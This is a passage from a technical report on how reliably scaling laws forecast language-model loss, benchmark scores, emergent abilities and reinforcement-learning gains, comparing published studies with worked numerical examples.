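A developer can avoid some of this trouble by forecasting only at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. When Videau and colleagues held back the 112 Farseer runs that used the most compute, the old formula's average error was 2.34% and the new one's was 0.60%. A simple power law in compute, fitted separately for each ratio, had an error of 0.99%. For ratios near the best one, the power law was the most accurate method, with an error of 0.77%. This may be why ladders with a fixed ratio have produced such good forecasts, but a developer can't use such a ladder to find the best ratio.

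### Kaplan against Chinchilla

The best-known failure of extrapolation in the field came from the choice of ratio between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, and concluded that developers with more compute should spend most of it on larger models and increase the text more slowly. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow at about the same rate. Developers had already followed the earlier advice, and Lourie and colleagues count GPT-3 among the models trained on too little text as a result.

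This kind of disagreement is about exponents, so it grows with scale. Open Athena cites a DeepSeek fit on one dataset in which the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, where C is compute. With those exponents, a hundredfold increase in compute means a model 29 times larger and 3.5 times as much text, whereas equal growth means ten times as much of each. After two generations of hundredfold increases, the DeepSeek exponents give 830 times the parameters and 12 times the text, while equal growth gives 100 times as much of each.

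Later researchers traced the disagreement to details that mattered most in the smallest models. According to Li and colleagues, Porian and colleagues (2024) could reproduce both conclusions by changing four things: how long the learning rate warmed up, whether it decayed afterwards, which parameters counted towards model size, and how well each model was tuned. Pearce and Song (2024) emphasized the parameter count, because Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters. These turn tokens into numbers and make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one, so leaving them out bends the curve for the smallest models and changes its slope.

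The later law had problems too. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) couldn't recover the published constants when they tried to reproduce Hoffmann and colleagues' direct fit, although the practical rule of about 20 tokens per parameter still held. Researchers also disagree about which detail mattered most. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable law from each, which suggests that the counting method mattered less than tuning, at least for their models. Kaplan and colleagues' losses had followed smooth curves over many orders of magnitude, so developers couldn't have detected the law's error from the quality of the fit.

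### How far very small models reach

Many researchers responded by distrusting small models altogether. Li and colleagues, for example, found that scaling laws based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. But Lourie and colleagues argue that such models can work if researchers tune them thoroughly enough.

They fitted laws to models with about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, used models with 67 and 134 million to check their methods, and reserved models with 268 million for the final test. At each size, they drew settings such as the learning rate and batch size at random and trained a model with each combination. With 4 combinations per size, they could see no scaling law. With 16, they could not estimate one reliably, and with 64 the law was visible but its forecasts were poor. They needed 256 combinations per size to get an accurate law.

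Small models need such a long search because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. But small models also take much less compute to train. If text grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues also found that letting the learning rate decay at the end of training cut the forecasts' squared error on the test models by 98%.

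After these steps, the law predicted the loss at 268 million parameters with a typical error of about 0.004 bits per character. A model that size is eight times as large as the largest one used to fit the law, a gap Lourie and colleagues describe as an order of magnitude. It was also trained on eight times as much text, so it used 64 times the compute, which is a little less than one generation.

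The forecasts became unreliable at scales further from the experiments. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with separate random samples of 128 runs at each of the four sizes. The resulting curves agreed near the data, but their floors, the values where they level off, varied widely, and the floor makes up most of the forecast at large scales. The runs were well tuned and all used the same recipe, so the disagreement came from sampling alone.

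The assumption made about the floor can reverse a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put normalization layers, the parts of a model that keep its internal numbers in a stable range. Putting them before each block, which is now standard, worked better at every size near the data. The extrapolated curves eventually crossed in favor of the older design when each design had its own fitted floor, but the newer design remained better when both had to share one. The runs could not show which assumption was right, so they chose the newer design because it was better near the data and easier to tune.

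### What makes a long forecast more reliable

If the error comes only from noise, repeating small runs reduces it with the least compute. In the regression example, running the five-run ladder twice reduces the standard error at 10^26 FLOP from 1.9σ to 1.4σ. Adding a single run at 10^23 FLOP instead gives the same reduction but uses nine times as much compute as the second ladder.

A larger top run is worth doing for other reasons. It makes curves A and B easier to tell apart, since they differ by at most 0.3% between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, but by 0.6% at 10^23 and 1.4% at 10^24. It can also reveal that the formula has stopped working, which repeating runs at the old sizes can't do. Very small runs could separate the curves with less compute, since A and B differ by over 3% at 10^18 FLOP. But that works only if the same power law still holds at that scale and the developer has tuned the models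 well, and both conditions are most likely to fail for the smallest models.

Developers can test a law by holding back some of their existing runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends either withholding some compute budgets from the fit or checking the law against a larger run. The withheld runs should be the largest ones, because Videau and colleagues' results show that a test inside the fitted range proves little. The distance beyond that range also matters. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* tested its laws at 2.5 and 5 times the compute of the fitted runs, which is useful but far short of a generation. Suppose curve A is true and a developer has fitted curve B. A test at ten times the compute of the largest run would find an error of 0.6%, which most people would call a success. The developer would still overestimate the compute needed to match A's loss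 at 10^26 FLOP by a factor of about 600.

Publishing a range instead of a single number also helps. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) gives 95% confidence intervals for its extrapolations. The intervals account for uncertainty in all the fitted constants, including how errors in one constant offset errors in another, so they extend the regression formula to cases where the floor is unknown. The calculation treats the curve as roughly linear in its constants near the best fit, so it can miss very different curves that fit almost as well.

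Mlodozeniec and Frei's method finds those curves. It divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates the lowest fitting error possible in each box. It discards boxes where that error is too high compared with the best fit found so far, and splits the rest into smaller boxes. The remaining boxes contain every near-optimal fit within the chosen limits, and the highest and lowest forecasts among them form a guaranteed range. The guarantee covers only curves of the chosen formula, so the true result could fall outside the range if the formula is wrong.

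A Bayesian method can allow for several formulas at once. It starts with a range of plausible curves, gives more weight to those that match the observed runs, and reports the spread of their forecasts. Lee, Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to do this in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), using artificial curves, some of which changed slope or even rose for a while before falling again. They report that its uncertainty estimates on real scaling data were better than those of the alternatives they tried, particularly when there were few observations.

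However, if a curve was still falling at the last observed run, Lee and colleagues trained the network to predict no change of slope after that point. They reasoned that almost anything could happen at an unseen break, and that allowing for one would make the intervals too wide to be useful. Their intervals therefore cover noise and uncertainty about the shape of the existing curve, but not the chance that the curve bends beyond the largest run.

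## Does a predicted loss say what the next model will be able to do?

A predicted loss gives only a rough idea of what the next model will be able to do. Researchers have predicted a model's average score over many tests to within a few percentage points when the model used about ten times the compute of their experiments. Forecasts for single tests are less reliable, with some coming within one point and others missing by ten. When the small models can't do a task at all, the researchers who tried to predict when progress would start succeeded only up to about four times the compute of their experiments.

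### From loss to a test score

Researchers call a test of what a model can do, such as answering exam questions or writing code that works, a downstream task. Most forecasts of downstream scores take two steps. The forecaster first fits a scaling law for the loss, then fits a second curve that relates loss to the score, and feeds the predicted loss into it. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, use an S-shaped second curve:

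accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score of a model that guesses, a + b is the score at which the curve levels off, L₀ is the loss halfway between those two scores, and k sets the curve's steepness. L is the model's loss on the correct answers to the test, which is closer to what the test measures than the loss on general text.

The alternative is to skip the loss and relate the score directly to compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, use

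−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose a model scores 20% and α is 0.2. A hundred times the compute divides −log Q by 2.5, which raises the score to 53%, and another hundredfold raises it to 77%. A model with a hundredth of the compute would have scored 2%. The formula therefore produces an S-shaped curve too.

A test score can change sharply even when the loss changes smoothly, because many tests require a long run of correct tokens. Suppose a model has to write 50 tokens exactly right and gives each correct token a probability of e^(−L), where L is its loss on those tokens. Its chance of getting all 50 right is e^(−50L).

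| Loss per token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 8% |
| 0.025 | 29% |
| 0.0125 | 54% |

The loss halves at every step. But on a test of 100 such problems, the first model would almost certainly score zero and the second would score zero or one, so a researcher with only these two models would see no trend to extend.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called it "emergence" when models perform at chance level up to some scale and then start to improve. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that emergence comes from the choice of measure. Scoring by exact match produces a jump, while the probability of the correct answer rises smoothly. The table shows that this can happen. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) object that people often care about the abrupt measure, since a program either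 works or doesn't. They also found emergence on two standard tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, even when they scored models by probability. The choice of measure therefore explains some jumps but probably not all, and a forecaster who needs the pass rate has to predict the jump either way.

### GPT-4's coding forecast

OpenAI avoided part of this problem by forecasting the logarithm of the pass rate. Its target was HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short Python function, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an approximate power law for the average over a set of problems:

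−(average of log pass rate) = A·C^(−α)

In the 50-token example, −log of the pass rate is 50 times the loss, so if the loss on the answers follows a power law in compute, −log of the pass rate does too. OpenAI fitted this law to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, a gap of one and a half generations. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training and used only information from before that training began.

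OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a graph for the third-easiest group and described the predictions as very accurate. It said the predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. As with the loss forecast, OpenAI gave no figure for the error.

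The problems OpenAI left out matter more than the error in its forecast. A very low pass rate is hard to measure, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given enough attempts. It was therefore predicting how fast the small models' existing ability would improve. OpenAI made no forecast for the 15 hardest problems, where a larger model was most likely to do something new.

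The average logarithm of the pass rate also does not determine how many problems a model solves. A model that passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has the same average logarithm as a model that passes both 30% of the time, but the first solves an average of 1.0 problems when it tries each once, and the second solves 0.6. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on the whole test, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI did not publish a forecast of GPT-4's score.

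OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 reversed a downward trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models did worse. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, so extending the curve from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline.

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, an outside forecaster used the full two-step method to predict its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. The forecaster predicted a loss of 1.87 from published scaling laws, then used a straight line through earlier models' results to convert it to a score of 79.4%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, seven points higher. It got 13.6% of the questions wrong, compared with the 20.6% implied by the forecast, which overstated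 the number of mistakes by about half.

Some of that miss probably came from the compute figure, since the forecaster assumed about a quarter of what Epoch AI later estimated. The forecast is more useful as an indication of how sensitive MMLU scores are to loss. Working backwards from the actual score, the forecaster got a loss of about 1.85, only 1% below the prediction. The best published loss forecasts are off by up to 1%, so by this rough conversion even one of those could leave the MMLU score uncertain by seven points.

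### Averages are easier than single tests

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) measured the two-step method's error with a back-test, a check against past results left out of the fit. Epoch collected scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. It estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, fitted S-shaped curves to the weaker models' scores, and compared the curves' predictions for the stronger models with their actual scores.

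For combined scores, the average error was 6 percentage points at ten times the compute, or half a generation, and it grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. Individual BIG-Bench tasks were harder to predict. Epoch predicted more than half of them with an error below 10%, but some errors were much larger. The method also needed the weaker models to have made some progress already, because low scores alone gave little warning of a steep rise. But the models came from different developers and were trained with different recipes, so a company should find forecasting easier with its own series of increasingly large models.

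Gadre and colleagues compared loss and scores within one experiment. They trained 104 models on three collections of text and used a few small ones to forecast two larger ones. To predict loss, they needed five runs that used 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. Their forecast was within 0.7% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which took 300 times as much compute. The error was also 0.7% for a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

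Forecasting test scores required adding a much larger run to the ladder, which raised its total to 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP. The 6.9-billion-parameter model then used only about 20 times as much compute as the ladder. The forecast was for the share of wrong answers, averaged over 17 tasks. On one collection of text, it was off by 0.05% of the true value. Without the extra run, the error rose to 10.64%.

The 0.05% was partly luck, since the same method was off by 0.14% on the second collection and 2.94% on the third. The average also hid much larger errors on individual tests:

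| Test | C4 text | RedPajama text | RefinedWeb text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 29% | 5% | 26% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15% | 14% | 17% |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 80% | 26% | 82% |
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |

These errors are percentages of the true share of wrong answers. If a model got 30% of the HellaSwag questions wrong, an 82% error would mean a forecast of about 5% or 55%. Forecasts that are too high on some tests cancel forecasts that are too low on others, which makes the average accurate. An accurate average helps a developer who wants a general idea of a model's quality, but not someone who needs to know whether it will have one particular ability.

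Gadre and colleagues also chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance. The average they predicted accurately therefore covers only tasks that small models could already do to some extent.

### Forecasts for eight separate tests

Bhagia and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, tried to predict performance on individual tasks across a larger gap in compute. They trained a ladder of 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on between one and ten times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The targets were two models from the institute's OLMo 2 series, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the compute for the two targets together. By our calculation, the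 targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the ladder's largest run, a gap of roughly one generation.

| Test | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
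| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The forecasts for the first four tests were within about 2 points, which is impressive this far ahead. The other four missed by an average of 6.9 points. On the two ARC tests, both steps made the forecast score too low. The first predicted too high a loss, and the second gave too low a score even for the correct loss. Bhagia and colleagues found that scores on the badly predicted tests often fluctuated between neighbouring checkpoints, the saved copies of a model during training. A developer can measure this noise to learn which forecasts to distrust.

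Across the eight tests, the average error was about 4 points. The 13-billion-parameter model, with 2.4 times the compute of the smaller one, scored only 1.6 points higher on average. The method could place both models in roughly the right range, but its error was larger than the difference between their scores.

Two other choices made forecasting easier. Bhagia and colleagues dropped two tests because the ladder models' scores did not rise steadily with scale. They also scored each possible answer separately instead of listing the options and asking for a letter. Models can't reliably answer by letter until they have several billion parameters, so scores from ladder models with at most 1.3 billion would have shown no trend to fit.

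### Why scores stray from the loss

Epoch's worst errors were mostly on multiple-choice tasks. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found one reason: the loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the correct answer, but whether the model gets the question right also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong choices.

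Suppose a small model gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 3% and the most probable wrong answer 2%, with the rest spread over text outside the options. A larger model gives them 6% and 8%. Its loss on the correct answer is lower by log 2, or 0.69, but it gets the question wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how strongly the score on each test question correlated with training compute in five families of models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Only 40% did when the score was that probability relative to the other options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Other tests showed the same pattern.

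This result is also relevant to the dispute about emergence, because Schaeffer led the 2023 paper that attributed emergence to abrupt measures. In the new study, performance was still hard to predict with the Brier score, a smooth measure based on the probabilities of all the options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest also fitting scaling laws to the probabilities of the wrong answers. That might work for multiple-choice tests, but an open question has too many possible wrong answers to list.

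*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested. Only 18 of them (39%) showed a close linear relationship between test scores and a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to fit, or showed no trend.

The 39% success rate is specific to the models and tasks studied. The models had at most 6.9 billion parameters and many were far smaller, so some of the 28 tasks may have been too hard for them. A narrow range of losses can also hide a trend. Lourie and colleagues give the example of BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, which showed no trend in a second group's experiments because the models' losses were too similar, but did show one over the wider range that Gadre and colleagues covered.

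Their other examples are harder to dismiss. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer options. Results also depended on the text used to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when loss was measured on web text, but the order reversed when it was measured on computer code. A forecaster therefore has to check the relationship between loss and score for each task and set-up, which requires small models that can already do the task.

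### Abilities the small models lack

If every small model performs at chance level, there is no rising curve to fit. Snell and colleagues got around this by fine-tuning the models, which means training them a little more on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a higher loss, so a weak model can show progress that would otherwise appear only in a stronger one. More examples move the threshold further. Snell and colleagues measured it for many amounts of data D and fitted

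E(D) = k·(log D)^α + c

where E is the loss at which progress begins. They then extended the curve down to the few examples that a prompt contains, which gives the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and tested it on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions. It worked at 4.3 times the compute for MMLU, 3.9 times for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 2.3 times for CoLA, a grammar test, and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA. They write that this is far less than the thousandfold range of OpenAI's coding forecast, which was for an ability that had already appeared.

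Even these figures are somewhat generous, because Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They calculated that lowering the loss by 0.15 in another series of models, Meta's LLaMA 2, would take about 325 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. On that scale, an error of 0.1 corresponds to a nearly threefold difference in model size, which is not much smaller than the lead. The calculation was part of a forecast that LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a difficult set of coding problems at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not test the forecast because they had no LLaMA 2 model larger than 70 billion parameters.

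### Newer methods

Krajewski and colleagues dispute the view that downstream forecasts are unreliable. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the direct law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, the average error was 2.0 percentage points and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

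In a separate comparison on the same runs, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points and the two-step method 4.4 to 4.7, depending on the shape of the second curve. Krajewski and colleagues argue that errors in the first step grow in the second, but their version of the two-step method may not be the best one. Bhagia and colleagues had an average error of about 4 points at more than ten times the distance, though on a different set of tests.

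The direct law does not solve the problem of missing abilities either. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and found it reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varied by task. When they trained models on C4 alone, which is mostly ordinary web text, scores on maths and code stayed at chance level. The direct law therefore depends on the training recipe, as a law for loss does. The study did not cover post-training.

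In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network instead of a fixed formula. They trained it on the score histories of 144 training runs, each tested on 66 tasks, so that it could learn the different shapes these histories take. For a new run, the network predicts later scores from the scores so far and the model's probabilities for individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though Hu and colleagues gave the S-curve the true later losses. About 90% of the improvement came from using the score history and a flexible curve, and the rest from the token probabilities.

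However, the network needs data from the first 20% of a run to forecast the other 80%, so a developer can't use it before starting the large run. Even then, it extrapolates at most fivefold in compute. It could help a developer decide whether to stop a disappointing run. Hu and colleagues report that it picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curve.

### How much shorter the reach is

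The following table converts these distances into generations.

| Target of the forecast | Compute multiple | Generations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | about 300 | 1.2 | 0.7% |
| Log pass rate on selected coding problems | at least 1,000 | 1.5 | not published |
| Eight separate tests | about 80 and 200 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.3 to 11 points |
| Average of 17 tests | about 20 | 0.7 | up to 3% of the share of wrong answers |
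| Combined scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU | 10 | 0.5 | 6 points |
| Start of a new ability | 1.9 to 4.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | up to 0.1 in loss |

Gadre and colleagues provide the fairest comparison because they forecast both loss and benchmark scores for the same model with the same recipe. They forecast loss about 1.2 generations ahead and average scores about 0.7 generations ahead. The gap is larger in compute, because the smaller training runs behind the score forecast used 11 times as much compute as those behind the loss forecast.

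When forecasting the score on a single test, the size of the error matters more than how far ahead the forecast reaches. The eight forecasts for OLMo 2 reached as far ahead as many good loss forecasts, but a developer could not have known in advance that the MMLU forecast would be within a point and the ARC-Challenge forecast off by more than ten. Forecasts of abilities that have not yet appeared have been shown to work at most a third of a generation ahead, about a quarter as far as forecasts of loss. A laboratory planning a model with 100 times the compute of its experiments can therefore forecast the loss well and many familiar test scores roughly, but it has no tested way to predict which new abilities the model will have.

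## What changes between generations that earlier experiments could not measure?

A laboratory can run a scaling ladder only on one recipe at a time, and that recipe must already exist. Between one flagship model and the next, developers change much of the recipe. They collect new text, redesign the network and add training methods that nobody had tried when the earlier ladder ran. Even a perfect fit to GPT-3's ladder in 2020 could not have measured the effect of training a model on millions of its own attempts at maths problems, because nobody was training large language models that way yet.

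Some of these changes shift the loss curve. Others barely affect the loss but change what a model with that loss can do, which is harder to notice in advance.

### New data

Two models can predict ordinary web text equally well and still differ at answering science questions. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated what causes such differences, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They changed one part of the recipe at a time, trained again from scratch, and compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to tests such as MMLU and ARC. For each recipe they fitted

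L(test) ≈ K·(L(text) − E(text))^κ + E(test)

The two E terms are floors, and K and κ are fitted constants. Checkpoints from small and large models, early and late in training, fell on the same curve, with the better models further along it. A change to the recipe could therefore either leave the new checkpoints on the old curve or put them on a new one.

Switching the training text between three large collections moved the curve substantially. Switching the architecture from Llama to Mamba barely moved it, even though Llama looks back at all the earlier tokens while Mamba compresses them into a running summary. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, usually made a small difference, and model size and optimizer settings made little or none. Two models with equal loss therefore have roughly equal ability if they were trained on the same data, but may not if their data differed.

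The result is limited because the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves mostly had a little over 400 million parameters, and because "ability" here means the loss on correct answers, which is smoother than a test score. Mamba followed its curve on ARC-Challenge without scoring above chance. Still, Lourie and colleagues already assume the result in their method for small experiments, and they restrict that method to research that improves the model while holding the data fixed.

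A laboratory with a new data mixture therefore has to refit both steps of a forecast, from compute to loss and from loss to test scores. Reusing the old second step could even lead it to forecast a fall in test scores that actually rise. For example, if a developer replaces some web pages with mathematics, the model may become slightly worse at predicting web pages but much better at mathematics.

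Repeated text causes a different problem, because large runs need it and small runs don't. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of good text and plans a run that needs 20 trillion. If model size and text grow at the same rate, a ladder run with a hundredth of the compute needs only 2 trillion tokens. It repeats nothing, so the ladder can't show how much a second pass over the text helps. The developer can imitate the large run by giving each small run only half the text it needs, but must first know how many passes the large run will make. Repetition may also affect ability at a given loss. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared models trained on The Pile with models trained on a deduplicated version, the two groups fell on slightly different curves.

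Text written by other models (synthetic text) is harder to test in advance. If the current flagship writes part of the next one's training data, that data does not exist when the developer runs the current flagship's ladder. The effect can also depend on which model is trained on the text. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on the same 40,000 maths solutions, all written by Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. A smaller Qwen3 model improved on some tests of knowledge and planning but got worse on many others. Google's Gemma 3 got worse across the board outside maths. Cheng and colleagues think the Qwen3 model did better because it resembled the model that wrote the solutions. The experiment used fine-tuning, so it is only indirect evidence about synthetic text in pretraining.

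### New architectures and optimizers

A better architecture or optimizer can change the level of the loss curve, lowering loss by the same factor at every scale, or it can change the slope, making loss fall faster as models grow. The benefit of a change in slope therefore depends on scale.

Suppose the old recipe has an excess loss of A·C^(−α) and the new one has A′·C^(−α′), with the same floor. We can ask how many times more compute the old recipe would need to match the new one. Setting A·(mC)^(−α) equal to A′·C^(−α′) gives

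m = (A/A′)^(1/α) · C^((α′−α)/α)

If the exponents are equal, m is constant, so a recipe worth three times the compute in a small run is worth three times the compute in a large one. If the new exponent is larger, m grows with scale. Raising the exponent from 0.15 to 0.16 multiplies m by 100^(0.01/0.15), or 1.36, each generation.

Marin's switch to a mixture-of-experts architecture is a measured example of a change in level. Its theoretical 6.7-fold speedup equals about 0.4 of a generation of extra compute. That figure comes from a single comparison at one scale, so it can't show whether the gain would be the same in a run a hundred times larger.

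Xiao's modified recipe, which rescaled the gradients passed to the optimizer, is an example of a change in slope. Its loss curve crossed the baseline's. Parallel lines can't cross, so the modification must have changed the slope or bent the curve.

Changes in the slope of a scaling curve are easy to miss. Across experiments that span a hundredfold range of compute, a difference of 0.01 in the exponent changes the excess loss by about 4.5%. If the excess loss is 0.5 and the total loss is 2.2, the total changes by only 1%. With a noisy training recipe, changing the random seed alone can produce a difference that large. A laboratory can reduce the noise with more runs, but it can't test a change that nobody has invented yet.

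### The same base model after different post-training

Post-training can change what a model does without any change in pretraining compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, ICML 2026) measured this effect in public models released from 2022 to 2026. The study used about 5,000 existing checkpoints and 2,000 that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves.

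Scores vary a lot even among models built on the same base. One version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 48% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. The next-best versions of the same base model scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues treat this as an outlier that may reflect overfitting to the tests or leaked answers. To keep such cases from dominating, they estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. They call it the capability boundary and fit an S-shaped curve to it:

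q(C) = y₀ + L·σ(a + β·log₁₀ C)

Here σ is the standard S-curve, which rises from 0 to 1, and L is the height of the rise. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimated boundary is 83% for following instructions, 56% for MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 54% for the hardest MATH problems.

Untuned base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on MATH and instruction following. A forecast from a base model is therefore much more likely to hold after a new post-training method is introduced if it concerns knowledge than if it concerns maths.

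Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next to see whether it was stable over time. On four of the six tests, the share of new models above the old boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%. The exceptions were maths, where the boundary kept rising, and to a lesser extent instruction following.

This is weaker evidence for long forecasts than it may seem, because the test involved no extrapolation to larger models. Each test period lasted three months, and Zhang and colleagues compared models only where the two periods' ranges of compute overlapped. The error also reflects only how many models beat the boundary, not by how much. A boundary set at the same score for every model, regardless of compute, had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve.

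Over a longer period, the changes were much larger. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the earliest date in the data to 94% at the latest. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Better post-training was probably not the only cause, since newer models of the same size may have been trained on far more text, and therefore with more compute. Still, a forecast of 13-billion-parameter models' maths performance based on the early models would have been badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues accept that a new kind of training recipe could raise the boundary at the same compute, and recommend refitting it when that happens.

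### Reinforcement learning has its own curve

Reinforcement learning is the kind of post-training that produced reasoning models. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning used to take a small share of total compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) says that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

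A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues state that the formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data.

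They tested it by fitting a curve to the early part of a run, then letting the run continue. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve up to 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour) and extended it to 100,000. For Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta, they fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended to 45,000. They describe both forecasts as close. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 2 percentage points of each other.

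The forecasts reached only 0.15 and 0.22 of a generation ahead, measured in reinforcement-learning compute. A bigger difference from a pretraining ladder is that each forecast covered the rest of a run that had already started. The method requires the actual model, so a laboratory can't use it until pretraining is over, whereas a ladder predicts a large model before it exists.

A run that is close to its ceiling is also easy to extrapolate. Suppose a model starts at a 20% pass rate, with a ceiling of 60% and B equal to 1. As compute grows from 10 to 20 times C_mid, its pass rate rises from 56.4% to 58.1%. Predicting no change would be wrong by less than 2 percentage points.

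Extending a run from an earlier point is harder, because a curve with a ceiling can look just like one without. The table compares the same invented curve with a straight line in log compute that matches its value and slope at C_mid.

| Reinforcement-learning compute | Curve with a ceiling | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × C_mid | 33.3% | 33.1% |
| 1 × C_mid | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 × C_mid | 46.7% | 46.9% |
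| 10 × C_mid | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| 100 × C_mid | 59.6% | 86.1% |

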